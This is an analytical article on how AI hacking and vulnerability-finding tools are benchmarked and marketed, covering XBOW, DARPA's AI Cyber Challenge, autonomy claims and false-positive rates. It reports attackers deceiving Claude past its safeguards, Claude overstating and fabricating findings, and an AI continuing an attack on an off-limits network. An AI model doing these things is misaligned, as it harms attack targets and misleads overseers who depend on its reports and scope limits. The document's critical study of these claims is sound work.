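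XBOW then hired five professional testers of varying seniority and gave them 40 hours. The most senior, Federico Muttis, solved 85% of the challenges, the same share as XBOW's system. The next best tester solved 59%, and the five together solved 87.5%. XBOW reported that Muttis beat the system on the hardest challenges and that the system beat all five testers on the easy and medium ones.

The headline comparison was 28 minutes for the machine against 40 hours for the people, but 40 hours was the limit XBOW had set, and it didn't report when each tester found their last flag. Solving 104 challenges one after another in 28 minutes would leave 16 seconds for each, so the system almost certainly attacked many at once. XBOW didn't say how many copies it ran or what they cost. The testers had an average of 23 minutes per challenge and may have failed some for lack of time.

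XBOW did warn that the exercise took place in a controlled setting. But sixteen months after releasing the challenges, XBOW (2026) wrote that in 2024 it had matched "a principal pentester's 40-hour manual assessment", which makes the exercise sound like a job for a client. In a real assessment, the tester has to decide where to look and may find nothing, whereas each of the 104 challenges contained a flag.

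XBOW published the challenges in November 2024, after which solutions could enter the training data of newer models. Other vendors soon reported higher scores. One of them, Keygraph, reported in *Achieving 96.15% Success on a Hint-Free, Source-Aware XBOW Benchmark* that its tool Shannon Lite had solved 100 of the 104 challenges. Shannon could read each application's source code (a "white-box" test), while XBOW's system and the human testers could not ("black-box"). Keygraph had also removed hints from the challenges. Access to the code makes the task easier and removing the hints makes it harder, so the score can't be compared directly with the original 85%. Keygraph itself said the results were not "apples-to-apples".

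A blog post by the makers of pwnkit, an open-source hacking tool, listed black-box scores of 92.3% for a product called KinoSec and 70% for pwnkit itself. They left two challenges out of their count because the servers ran out of resources. Excluding them is defensible if the aim is to measure the agent's skill, but less so if a customer would rent the same servers. By April 2026, pwnkit (2026) claimed to outperform "commercial pentest teams" on XBOW's challenges, but the passage that follows compares it with commercial software and describes it only as "competitive with" the best published results from a single model.

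Only four challenges separate KinoSec and Shannon, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish the best products. Penetrify, another vendor, wrote that a score on it "means little today" and that XBOW agreed the challenges were largely solved. Penetrify now advertises black-box testing, speed and working without human help instead. Those are reasonable things to compare, but the seller has again chosen them.

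### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

A contest organizer with nothing to sell can fix many of these problems. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025. The organizers planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, such as the network analyzer Wireshark, and seven teams' systems had to find and patch them without human help. The round lasted about 143 hours, and each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for AI models.

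According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA first announced 70 planted flaws, then corrected the total in a public note, which raised the share found from 77% to 86%. The organizers could report this share, known as recall, because they knew what they had planted.

The seven systems together found the 54 vulnerabilities, and a user who ran only one would have found fewer. Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, reported 28 vulnerabilities and 19 successful patches.

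The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. A later analysis by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, raised the count to 25 flaws and 12 patches. Several of its authors work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, so the analysis isn't independent, but it also reports the winner's failures.

Zhang and colleagues supplied the baseline that DARPA's announcement lacked. They ran ordinary fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program random variations of an input until it crashes. Without any AI, it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, or over half. This result somewhat overstates what fuzzing can do, because they aimed it only at parts of the programs that contained flaws. The competing systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing had missed, most of them in Java programs, and Zhang and colleagues credited much of this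 gain to language models.

The ranking is also a weaker measure of hacking skill than it seems. Team Atlanta won with 393 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between teams to reliability. Wireshark needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which probably crippled the systems in second and third place. Another team lost most of its patching points to a bug in the code that submitted patches. Team Atlanta admitted that it had nearly lost everything too. The organizers had just put "ossfuzz" in the project names, and hours before the deadline the team's engineers noticed that their system would not patch any file with "fuzz" in its path.

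DARPA's least helpful number was the cost, about $152 per "competition task". *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the slides that program manager Carney showed on stage, defined a task success as any of four things: a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct verdict on a warning from another tool, or a bundle linking such items. Each team could therefore score several successes from one flaw. Others soon dropped this definition. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* gave $152 as the average cost to find and patch a vulnerability, and so did ACTION, a research institute at the University of California, Santa Barbara, when promoting a finalist it had supported.

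The teams spent $359,000 in all, enough for about 2,360 successes at the advertised $152 each, but they found only 79 different flaws, even on the later count. A fairer estimate comes from Trail of Bits, which spent $39,600 and produced 19 successful patches, or about $2,100 per patch. That is 14 times the advertised figure, though it may still be cheap compared with human labor. The $2,100 excludes the cost of developing the system, for which each finalist had received $2 million.

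### What the finalists advertised

DARPA also published each team's share of correct submissions, so readers can check the teams' marketing. The table combines those figures with the cost per point that Trail of Bits calculated.

| Team | Score | Correct submissions | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.76 | 91.27% | $263 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.35 | 89.33% | $181 |
| Theori | 210.68 | 44.44% | $151 |
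| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.70 | 53.77% | $490 |
| Shellphish | 135.89 | 94.83% | $425 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.03 | 89.23% | $379 |
| Lacrosse | 9.59 | 42.86% | $751 |

Theori came third although most of its submissions were wrong, because the scoring rules penalized errors lightly. The rules multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of its submissions that were correct. A team with half its submissions correct kept 94% of its points. Maintainers might have penalized errors more heavily, since they would have had to read the wrong submissions. Even so, without the penalty Theori would have finished second and won $1.5 million more in prize money.

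Trail of Bits advertised "90% accuracy", a fair rounding of 89.33%, but the same post also said "greater than 90%", which is false. The company's product page still gives the 90% figure. That figure covers all kinds of submission, and Zhang and colleagues put the accuracy of the company's patches alone at 79%. Trail of Bits was otherwise unusually open. It praised its own efficiency at $181 per point directly below a table showing that Theori had done better. Its *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk* also described a practice round in which the company's system crashed after 3 of 18 challenges.

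The fourth-placed team was more selective. FuzzingBrain's *Our Key Achievements* advertises 28 vulnerabilities "in real-world projects", including six that were previously unknown. The competition's organizers had planted most of the other 22 in those projects. The page also claims "high accuracy", citing a rate of over 80% for judging other tools' warnings, the task that earned the fewest points. It doesn't mention that only 54% of the team's submissions were correct, or that Zhang and colleagues counted only 23% of its patches as correct. Even if each achievement is true, a buyer would underestimate how much checking the system's output needs.

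Theori's *Announcing Xint Code* (2025) presented a product that built on the company's success in the challenge. Theori said the tool had swept the database category of another contest, ZeroDay Cloud, with "zero human intervention", "beating out every human team". The flaws were in widely used databases such as PostgreSQL and Redis, so this result was more impressive than solving puzzles. But by December 2025 a "human team" could easily have been using AI too.

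*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), by researchers at William & Mary and IBM, studied a live, in-person CTF and compared people who had AI assistance with fully autonomous agents on the same challenges. The researchers found that the players were often the bottleneck, because they wrote poor prompts and gave the AI too little context. Vendors usually mention human help, if at all, as a small qualification to the AI's score. In this contest the help sometimes held the AI back, so readers can't tell from a phrase like "minimal human supervision" whether people raised or lowered the score.

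## "Fully autonomous": the human work behind the results

The makers of CAI said it had competed with "minimal human supervision". Other developers go further and call their systems "fully autonomous", or say they work "without human intervention". These phrases usually describe only the period from when someone starts the system to when it reports a flaw. People may have done a lot of work before and after that.

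### Where people enter

| Stage | What a person might do | When a claim of autonomy can fairly leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Pick a neglected test site over a bank's login page | When a customer would name the target anyway, but not when the claim is a rank or a count, which easy targets raise |
| Reading the rules | Notice that a program bans automated scanners | When a customer sets the limits, but not when the system supposedly ran by itself on a bounty platform |
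| Building the scaffold | Write the software that gives the model its tools | When the same scaffold serves every target, but not when engineers adjusted it after failing on this one |
| Hinting in prompts | Tell the model which file looks suspicious | Only when every target gets the same prompt |
| Checking findings | Reproduce each flaw and discard the false positives | When the claim is about who found the flaw, but not when it is about accuracy |
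| Rating severity | Decide that a flaw is critical | When the claim gives no ratings |
| Writing reports | Explain the flaw to a maintainer | Nearly always |

In most cases, whether a vendor can fairly call a result autonomous depends on whether somebody has to repeat the human work for each new target and whether the result would have been worse without it. All software involves human work, so a vendor needn't mention that people wrote the scaffold. Anthropic did mention it, writing that its researchers had developed scaffolds that let Mythos Preview turn flaws into working attacks "without any human intervention". The phrase is fair if the scaffolds were general, and less fair if the researchers built them around the flaws in question. In the same passage, Anthropic said that engineers with no formal security training had asked the model for an attack overnight and woken up to a working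 one. This is better evidence of autonomy, because those engineers could hardly have supplied expert hints.

The last three stages can take more human time than the search. Anthropic wrote that its staff or an outside firm reproduce each flaw that Mythos reports, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write a detailed report for the maintainers. This work doesn't make the search less autonomous, but it adds to the total cost.

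### XBOW's reviewers

XBOW wrote that its product "requires no human input" and then described human work at several stages. HackerOne hosts hundreds of thousands of potential targets, so XBOW built a scoring system that picked promising ones from signals such as login forms and the technology behind each site. Its staff used language models and "some manual curation" to work out what each program allowed. They got this wrong at least once, and a program that banned automatic scanners removed XBOW.

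De Moor told CyberScoop that a person gives the system a web address and perhaps login details, after which "off it goes". Any customer would expect to do that. But de Moor also said that needing more than 100 attempts at a task is a sign that engineers should tweak the system. CyberScoop doesn't report whether they then ran the improved version on the same website, but if they did, they deserve some credit for what it found.

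XBOW said that its security team had reviewed the reports to comply with HackerOne's policy on automated tools. In February 2025, Prins announced in *Welcome, Hackbots* that AI systems must not yet operate "in a fully autonomous manner" on the platform. Human experts had to investigate, validate and confirm every potential vulnerability before submitting it. XBOW sent most of its reports after that date, so those reports required human review however accurate its system was.

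XBOW reviewed the reports because of the policy, but it did not say how many candidates its reviewers threw out, so the effect of the review is unknown. If 10% of the candidates that reached them were false positives, the upper end of de Moor's range, the reviewers would have discarded about 118 and submitted 1,060. Had XBOW submitted those 118 as well, and had programs rejected them all as "not applicable", it would have lost about 590 points under HackerOne's current rules. Its 433 accepted reports earned roughly 3,030 points before bounties. The reviewers could therefore have protected the company's rank without finding any flaws themselves. If they rejected almost nothing, the review was a formality and XBOW's description of its machine was nearly right.

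XBOW's later marketing page, *Human-in-the-Loop AI Pentesting*, describes the product as AI-driven testing "with human oversight". People help set its limits, review results and take on the more complex cases. HackerOne's policy doesn't apply to a private customer's own tests, so it can't explain this division of labor. XBOW also warns that a human in the loop can become "a liability" if the system has to wait for approval at every step. The distinction between oversight and step-by-step approval is reasonable, and the 2025 post would have been more accurate if XBOW had made it there.

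### A scale of autonomy, and the veto argument

Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the lead developer of CAI, used XBOW as the main example in *Cybersecurity AI*, published in June 2025. He adapted the car industry's levels of driving automation to hacking:

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No tools | A person works without any software, which is practically impossible |
| 1 | Manual tools | Software carries out commands, and a person makes every decision |
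| 2 | LLM-assisted | A language model suggests attacks, and a person carries them out |
| 3 | Semi-automated | AI completes whole attacks in well-defined situations, and a person validates results and handles surprises |
| 4 | Cybersecurity AIs | AI handles the whole assessment, including suggested fixes, with minimal human intervention |
| 5 | Autonomous | AI handles every task in all conditions without people; no such system exists |

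Mayoral-Vilches put XBOW and CAI at Levels 3 to 4. He argued that "any veto point" makes people a working part of the system's decisions, even if they review its output hours later, so a system whose reports need a person's approval can't be at Level 5. He also didn't accept XBOW's validators as a substitute for the person, because he saw them as scripted tests that cannot judge unfamiliar cases.

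This is correct if "fully autonomous" means Level 5, which by definition rules out human intervention. But a final check doesn't usually change who found a bug. If a junior tester finds a flaw and a manager approves the report, the junior tester still found it.

When a human reviewer has to reject many of a tool's candidates, the reviewer is doing much of the finding. Imagine a program with 10,000 functions, 20 of which contain a vulnerability. A tool that flags all 10,000 has perfect recall, but the person who picks out the 20 has found the vulnerable functions. If another tool flags those 20 and one other, and a person removes the extra one, the tool has found them. A person can reject candidates in both cases, so the share they reject is much better evidence of who found the flaws than the fact that they can reject them.

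Anthropic reports that outside security firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings by Claude that they had reviewed, although its *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that this counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. By these numbers, Claude found the flaws and the firms weeded out a few mistakes. The confirmed share can be much lower for a single project. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, recounted that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, got one confirmed vulnerability from five reported Mythos findings. Anthropic also sent 3,225 findings directly to maintainers without outside review, warning that they "may contain false positives", which left the maintainers to do the human check.

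The scale also mixes what a system can do with what people allow it to do. Even a flawless system could not have reached Level 5 on HackerOne in 2025, because the platform forbade it to submit reports without a human. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledged that legal and ethical problems might keep Level 5 theoretical forever. If so, Level 5 can't help buyers compare products.

He also has a commercial interest, since his employer, Alias Robotics, competes with XBOW. His table of levels lists CAI as the example for Level 4, but in the text he describes it as working toward that level. He also writes that a system with required human clicks is at Level 3 "at most". A human supervises CAI's choices, so by that rule it may not reach Level 4 either.

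His practical worry is more convincing. A company that buys a "fully autonomous" tool may cut back on the people who check its work, so nobody may be watching when the tool meets an unfamiliar system and is most likely to go wrong. The final check matters a great deal to that buyer, whether the tool or a person found the bugs.

### Google's wording, and the names on CVE records

Google described the human role quite fully in its first announcement about Big Sleep, an AI agent that its Project Zero and DeepMind teams built to find vulnerabilities. In 2024 the agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Google Project Zero (2024) said its researchers had picked SQLite because a team in DARPA's contest had found a flaw there. The researchers collected recent code changes, removed the trivial ones by hand, and adjusted the prompt so that the agent saw each change and looked for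 related problems. They gave it these starting points because they thought language models were better at this kind of search than at an open-ended one.

These were real hints, but they didn't reveal the flaw, which was only loosely related to the change the agent started from. The researchers failed to rediscover it with 150 processor-hours of fuzzing. They also warned that a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. They didn't say how many runs had failed, but their announcement gave readers a good idea of what people had contributed.

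Google's executives were less precise in July 2025, when Walker (2025) wrote in *A summer of security* that "based on intel from Google Threat Intelligence", Big Sleep had discovered another SQLite flaw, which hackers were about to use. Walker believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack. In The Record's *Google says 'Big Sleep' AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, a Google spokesperson explained that human analysts had found traces of the planned attack but could not immediately identify the flaw. They passed the clues to colleagues, who "leveraged Big Sleep to isolate the vulnerability".

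The analysts' difficulty suggests that Big Sleep did something useful. But it was looking for a flaw that people already knew existed, which is easier than searching a program that may have none. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, wrote that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to pore over two versions of the source code, so the clues, which Google declined to describe, may have narrowed the search a good deal.

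Google's clearest description of what people did and what the AI did came that August, with Big Sleep's first batch of reported flaws. In a statement excerpted on Slashdot, Google said a human expert checked reports before they went out, but each flaw was "found and reproduced by the AI agent without human intervention". The statement doesn't include who chose the targets or what the prompts contained.

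CVE records are a poor substitute for such statements. In April 2026, VulnCheck collected the 40 records whose credit fields named Anthropic's researchers or partners. The credits for Firefox flaws name seven people "using Claude from Anthropic". Others name Calif.io, an outside security firm, "in collaboration with Claude and Anthropic Research". The credit for one flaw in the encryption library wolfSSL is "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" and doesn't mention Claude.

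The credits aren't enough to conclude that Carlini found the wolfSSL flaw by hand, that Claude was a tool in the Firefox work, or that it was closer to a colleague at Calif.io. As VulnCheck pointed out, they follow no standard, and each organization that issues CVEs fills in the field its own way. For example, Anthropic's announcement said Mythos Preview found and exploited a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD fully autonomously, yet the record credits "Nicholas Carlini using Claude, Anthropic". The two are compatible, because somebody has to start the model and send the report even when the model does everything in between.

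### What "80 to 90%" measured

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to break into about 30 organizations, and had succeeded in a handful of cases. The episode was awkward for the company because the attackers had used deception to get past its safeguards, but it also advertised what Claude could do. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the AI had carried out 80 to 90% of "all tactical work" independently. In a shorter summary, Anthropic changed this to "80-90% of the campaign", which is a bigger claim because a campaign also includes choosing victims and preparing the software.

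Anthropic did not define a unit of work. It said it had inferred the share from the pace of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. The share depends heavily on what one counts:

- Time: in Anthropic's two worked examples, Claude ran for one to four hours while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes, and for two to six hours while a person spent 5 to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the time was therefore between 86% and 99%.
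- Requests: Claude made thousands of them, often several per second, so its share of individual actions must have been close to 100%.
- Critical decisions: Anthropic estimated four to six per hacking campaign. People made those, so Claude's share was zero.

The first two measures also count useless work. If Claude had spent another hour on a dead end, its share would have gone up.

Neither example includes the work of building the attackers' framework, the software that divided the operation into tasks and managed Claude's part in it. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called this the hardest part of the system and "human intensive", according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein estimated that the operation would otherwise have taken a team of about ten, but said it was "not fully automatic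 or fully agentic". Anthropic also acknowledged that it could see only how the attackers used Claude. It could not measure the hours they spent planning, programming or reading stolen documents elsewhere, so the percentage can't cover the whole campaign.

A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the attack's stated speed from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second". A person couldn't send requests that fast by hand, but ordinary scanning software easily can. The pace therefore shows that a machine was doing the work, but is much weaker evidence of how many decisions the machine made itself.

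Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organizations check whether the same attackers have been in their systems. Murray (2025) made the same criticism in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. This only partly answers the criticism, because it leaves out defenders who have no such agreement with the company.

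Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, and how often people had to intervene. Sharing indicators privately doesn't answer those questions, and an intervention count would be of little use to an attacker.

Academics disagreed about how much the AI's share of the work mattered. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa of the University of St. Gallen called the operation "a hybrid model" and found the 90% figure hard to believe. She said existing software and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, agreed that the attacks were simple but thought that critics who considered only their simplicity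 had missed the point, because the AI had largely run the operation itself. Both descriptions fit the evidence, since a person could approve every important step and still attack far more victims than before.

The best reason to doubt the figure comes from Anthropic's own report, which states that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work, and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic's shorter summary also mentions occasional fabrication but omits the word "frequently". According to the full report, the attackers had to validate all claimed results carefully, which is hard to reconcile with an operator spending 2 to 10 minutes reviewing up to four hours of work. Either the checking was less careful than Anthropic said, or people did more than Anthropic's examples show. Murray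 suggested that the false claims might also explain why so few of the attacks succeeded.

### What human testers still do

Easterly's question about how often people intervene has an answer for at least one experiment. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 penetration testers, paired them by experience, and gave each eight hours to attack an identical practice network. One member of each pair could use Claude Code running a DeepSeek model, while the other had no AI.

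All 20 assisted testers began by handing the entire job to the AI, but they then intervened 1,131 times, or about once every eight and a half minutes each. They told the AI what to do next in 48% of these interventions and restricted or stopped it in 21%. They corrected an error in only 40. A company that discloses only a final review may therefore be leaving out the larger human contribution, which in this experiment was directing the AI's next steps.

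Yu and colleagues also ran the same AI alone. It produced 22 valid findings, more than the average tester with AI (15.3) or without it (5.6), but it never got past the outer part of the network. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers did, compared with 3 of the 20 who worked unaided. The AI working alone kept working on one website, while a tester whose AI had stalled on the same site sent it to another and got through. This was one run with one model, and a stronger model might need less steering. Still, it shows that a count of findings can make an autonomous system look as good as a supervised one that got much further.

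People also had to correct the AI's reports. In one case, it described a suspected password flaw as an account takeover, although nobody had taken over an account. Another tester with the same flaw told the AI to state that the attack was incomplete. When two testers asked it to review its earlier notes, it found results it had left out. The testers missed some mistakes, including a report that named the wrong machine as the source of stolen passwords.

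Expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of the assisted testers' 411 candidate findings and, judging from the averages, about 19% of the unaided group's 139. Some of the rejected findings were real but duplicated another result, so neither figure is a false positive rate. The reviewers' workload tripled mainly because the assisted testers reported so many more findings.

A person's presence did little to keep the AI within its limits. Fifteen of the 20 assisted testers attacked something outside the permitted network at least once, compared with 2 of the 20 unaided testers. In one session, the AI listed an off-limits network among its suggestions and the tester selected it. The AI treated the selection as permission and continued even after identifying the network as outside the original instructions. Mayoral-Vilches would count that selection as human involvement, but the tester had authorized an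 attack that a supervisor was supposed to prevent.

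## Selected successes and unreported failures

Vendors choose which results to announce, and they seldom announce failures. A success means something different if a hundred other runs failed, whether a person or an AI directed them.

### What one success shows

Suppose a system can break into 1% of the websites in some large group, and its developer tries 500 of them. The chance of failing on all 500 is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%, so the developer has a 99.3% chance of at least one success to publish. For a system that can break into 5% of the websites, the chance is almost 100%. A report of one success is therefore almost no evidence about which of the two systems was used, and a report of three is not much more informative.

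| Result of trying 500 websites | System that succeeds on 1% | System that succeeds on 5% |
|---|---|---|
| At least one success | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| At least three successes | 88% | Almost 100% |
| Average number of successes | 5 | 25 |

Reporting total successes and attempts would make the two systems easy to tell apart, with 5 successes in 500 attempts for one and 25 in 500 for the other. Readers need both numbers because a developer with a bigger budget can make up for a weaker system by running more attempts. A system that succeeds on only 0.1% of websites has a 99.3% chance of at least one success if it tries 5,000.

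This arithmetic treats all targets as equally hard, which they aren't. One success against a very hard target proves that such an attack is possible, and that may be all a defender needs to know. An attacker can also keep trying until something works. But then the useful figure is the cost per success, which nobody can calculate without counting the failures.

Some comparisons include the failures. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review with authors from NIST, cites a test by Anthropic on flaws in browser engines. GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, developed complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, against 14% for Mythos Preview. The rates show that the two models were close on this test. A headline saying only that GLM 5.3 could write browser exploits would have been true without showing this, because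 even a model with a 1% success rate would have had a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 410 attempts.

A few published examples can raise doubts about a vendor's claim without being enough to settle them. Early in 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity vulnerabilities in open-source software, and it described three. According to SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, a reader named Joe Malcolm pointed out on a security mailing list that none of the three seemed to have a CVE and that two did not appear in any release. Malcolm asked whether the rest followed the same pattern, but three cases are too few to tell. If half of the 500 had CVEs, a random draw of three would contain none with a CVE about one time in eight, and Anthropic may not have chosen its examples at random. A real flaw can also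 lack a CVE, because maintainers can fix it without requesting one. SRLabs sells code audits by human experts, so it has a commercial reason to stress the effort of checking what AI reports.

### Heelan's hundred runs

In May 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan published *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, about a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel that an attacker could reach over a network. The title mentions only this success, which would have made good publicity on its own, but the post also gives the number of failures.

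Heelan had earlier found a different flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network, and used it to test OpenAI's o3 model. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program keeps using memory after giving it up, so an attacker may be able to put something else there. Heelan gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code containing the flaw, told it to look for use-after-free errors, and urged it to report nothing rather than something false. Heelan made the same request 100 times.

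In 8 runs o3 found the flaw, in 66 it concluded that the code had no bug, and Heelan counted 28 false positives. (These add up to 102, perhaps because some runs produced more than one report.) On these figures, 8 of 36 reports were right, a precision of 22%, even though the prompt had named the type of flaw and the code was short. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan called o3 a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7. The post gives the number of runs, so readers can check how strong the evidence for that is. If the two models were equally good, a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in five.

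Heelan next gave o3 a larger sample of about 12,000 lines, and it found the original flaw in only 1 of 100 runs. But another run described a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, CVE-2025-37899, in the code that logs users off. Heelan estimated the signal-to-noise ratio for this sample at about 1 to 50, but did not separate misses from false alarms.

The new flaw also showed that Heelan's proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate. The reason was already in some of o3's earlier reports, but Heelan admitted that, with so many false reports, a person might not have read each one carefully enough to notice. False alarms take time to dismiss, and they can also make people read the correct reports less carefully.

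The success rates are now out of date, but few vendors have matched the reporting. Heelan's next test, described in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026), came close. In January 2026, Heelan asked agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to write exploits for an unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. Each agent got ten runs, with a limit of 30 million tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) per run, or about $30 for Opus 4.5. Together they produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four. The hardest scenario needed a higher limit, and the successful run cost about $50, or closer to $150 including the other agents Heelan was running at the same time.

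Writing an exploit for a known flaw is a different task from finding one, so these results can't be compared with o3's 8%. Heelan also warned that QuickJS is at least ten times simpler than the JavaScript engines inside Chrome and Firefox. The post reports the number of exploits and solved scenarios but not the number of failed runs, though Heelan released the code and raw data. Heelan wanted AI developers to report the same way on hard targets, by stating how many billion tokens they had used to attack Linux or Firefox and how many exploits they got. "It doesn't matter if Y=0," Heelan wrote of the number of exploits, as long as the number of tokens was very large.

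### How often researchers report their attempts

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), an audit from a neighboring field, gives some idea of how common such reporting is. It examined 24 AI systems that carry out scientific research, mostly in machine learning. The developers of 16 (67%) disclosed how many attempts they had made and how they chose the results they presented. For the other 8, readers could not tell whether a result was the best of many attempts or the only one. Code was available for 20 systems, but only 9 (38%) came with random seeds or execution traces, the settings and logs needed to reproduce a run.

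The 67% is a rough figure. A second person reclassified ten of the systems from the abstracts alone and agreed with the first about selection only 60% of the time. They agreed 90% of the time about what the developers had released, so the 38% is more reliable.

Neither percentage applies directly to hacking tools. Vendors' blog posts don't go through peer review, as many research papers do, so they may well disclose less. An embargo can justify withholding traces, but it seldom justifies withholding the number of attempts.

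### Mythos and curl

A single failure can mislead as much as a single success. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan 178,000 lines of curl's source code. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, had signed a contract for direct access, but the access was delayed, so he accepted a report instead. The report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", which amused Stenberg because only the AI had confirmed them.

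Curl's security team spent several hours on the five findings and accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability. Three were false positives that described shortcomings curl's documentation already covered, and the team judged the last to be an ordinary bug. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the hype around the model "was primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it was noticeably better at finding flaws than earlier AI tools.

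In the same post, however, Stenberg called AI-powered analyzers "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional ones, and he expected that projects using them for the first time would find a huge number of problems. He also liked the rest of the Mythos report, which described about twenty bugs well and had barely any false positives.

Many people objected that curl was an unusually hard test. Three other AI tools had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes there in the previous eight to ten months, and Stenberg granted that the first tools had easier bugs to find. The Mythos report described curl as one of the most heavily tested and audited programs of its kind. A model could be much better than earlier tools and still find little in code that those tools had already helped fix.

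But by late May, halfway to its next release, curl had twelve confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication, a record for the project. If most of those were already in the code that Mythos scanned, the scan missed far more than it found. This is rare evidence of a tool's recall on real software, but the comparison is unflattering because it sets a single scan against weeks of work by many outside researchers, most of them probably using AI as well.

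Stenberg acknowledged that curl was only one project and that Mythos might do much better elsewhere. A system could find serious flaws in four projects out of five and still find none in the fifth. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the web's infrastructure, tried the model on 50 of its own code repositories. According to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won't stop the slop*, Cloudflare's security chief, Grant Bourzikas, reported significant progress on false positives and said that Mythos could prove a flaw by writing code to exploit it, which older models often could not. A test on 50 repositories is better evidence than a test on one, but the article gives no rate.

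Curl's next result was larger and harder to classify. In November 2026 a new Anthropic service that scans open-source projects sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) recorded the team's verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last one had the problem backward, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about. Of the findings, 11% were vulnerabilities and 91% pointed to something worth fixing. Curl had also become stricter about what counts as a "low" vulnerability, so some of the 36 might have qualified in May. Stenberg judged the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The distinction matters to maintainers because each vulnerability needs an advisory and a CVE as well as a fix.

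### Palo Alto Networks' 30%

Companies that scan their own products can count the false positives, because their engineers have to deal with them. The security company Palo Alto Networks scanned more than 130 of its products with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Mythos Preview. The company usually announces fewer than five CVEs a month. Its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026) announced 26, covering 75 issues, but gave no false positive rate.

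Palo Alto Networks did give a reporter a false-positive rate, which averaged roughly 30% according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). If that means the share of reports that were wrong, 75 real flaws would imply about 107 reports, 32 of them false. A large security company can easily check 107 reports.

However, the rate varied widely with the information researchers gave the models. A second article, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*, said the rate fell as the company taught the models about the environment they were searching. Neither article says how high it started or how low it went. Lee Klarich, the company's chief product officer, told Axios that his staff had spent "a tremendous amount of time" building the scaffold that supplied this context. The 30% therefore describes experts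 working on their own code with a scaffold made for it. A customer who simply pointed the same models at a program might have to discard a larger share.

Palo Alto Networks' unflattering number is more credible than most vendor figures because the company had little reason to invent it. But the company sells expertise, so it benefits from the news that these models need experts.

A false positive rate also doesn't count the flaws a scan missed. Flyingpenguin, a critical blog, pointed to a severe flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software that attackers had been trying to exploit since April 9. The company disclosed it on May 5, eight days before the announcement, without crediting AI. The blog inferred that the scan had missed the flaw, but it doesn't establish when the models examined that part of the code, or whether they flagged a flaw the company already knew about. Palo Alto Networks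 could have settled the matter by saying how many of its known flaws the models had found again.

### What "zero false positives" covers

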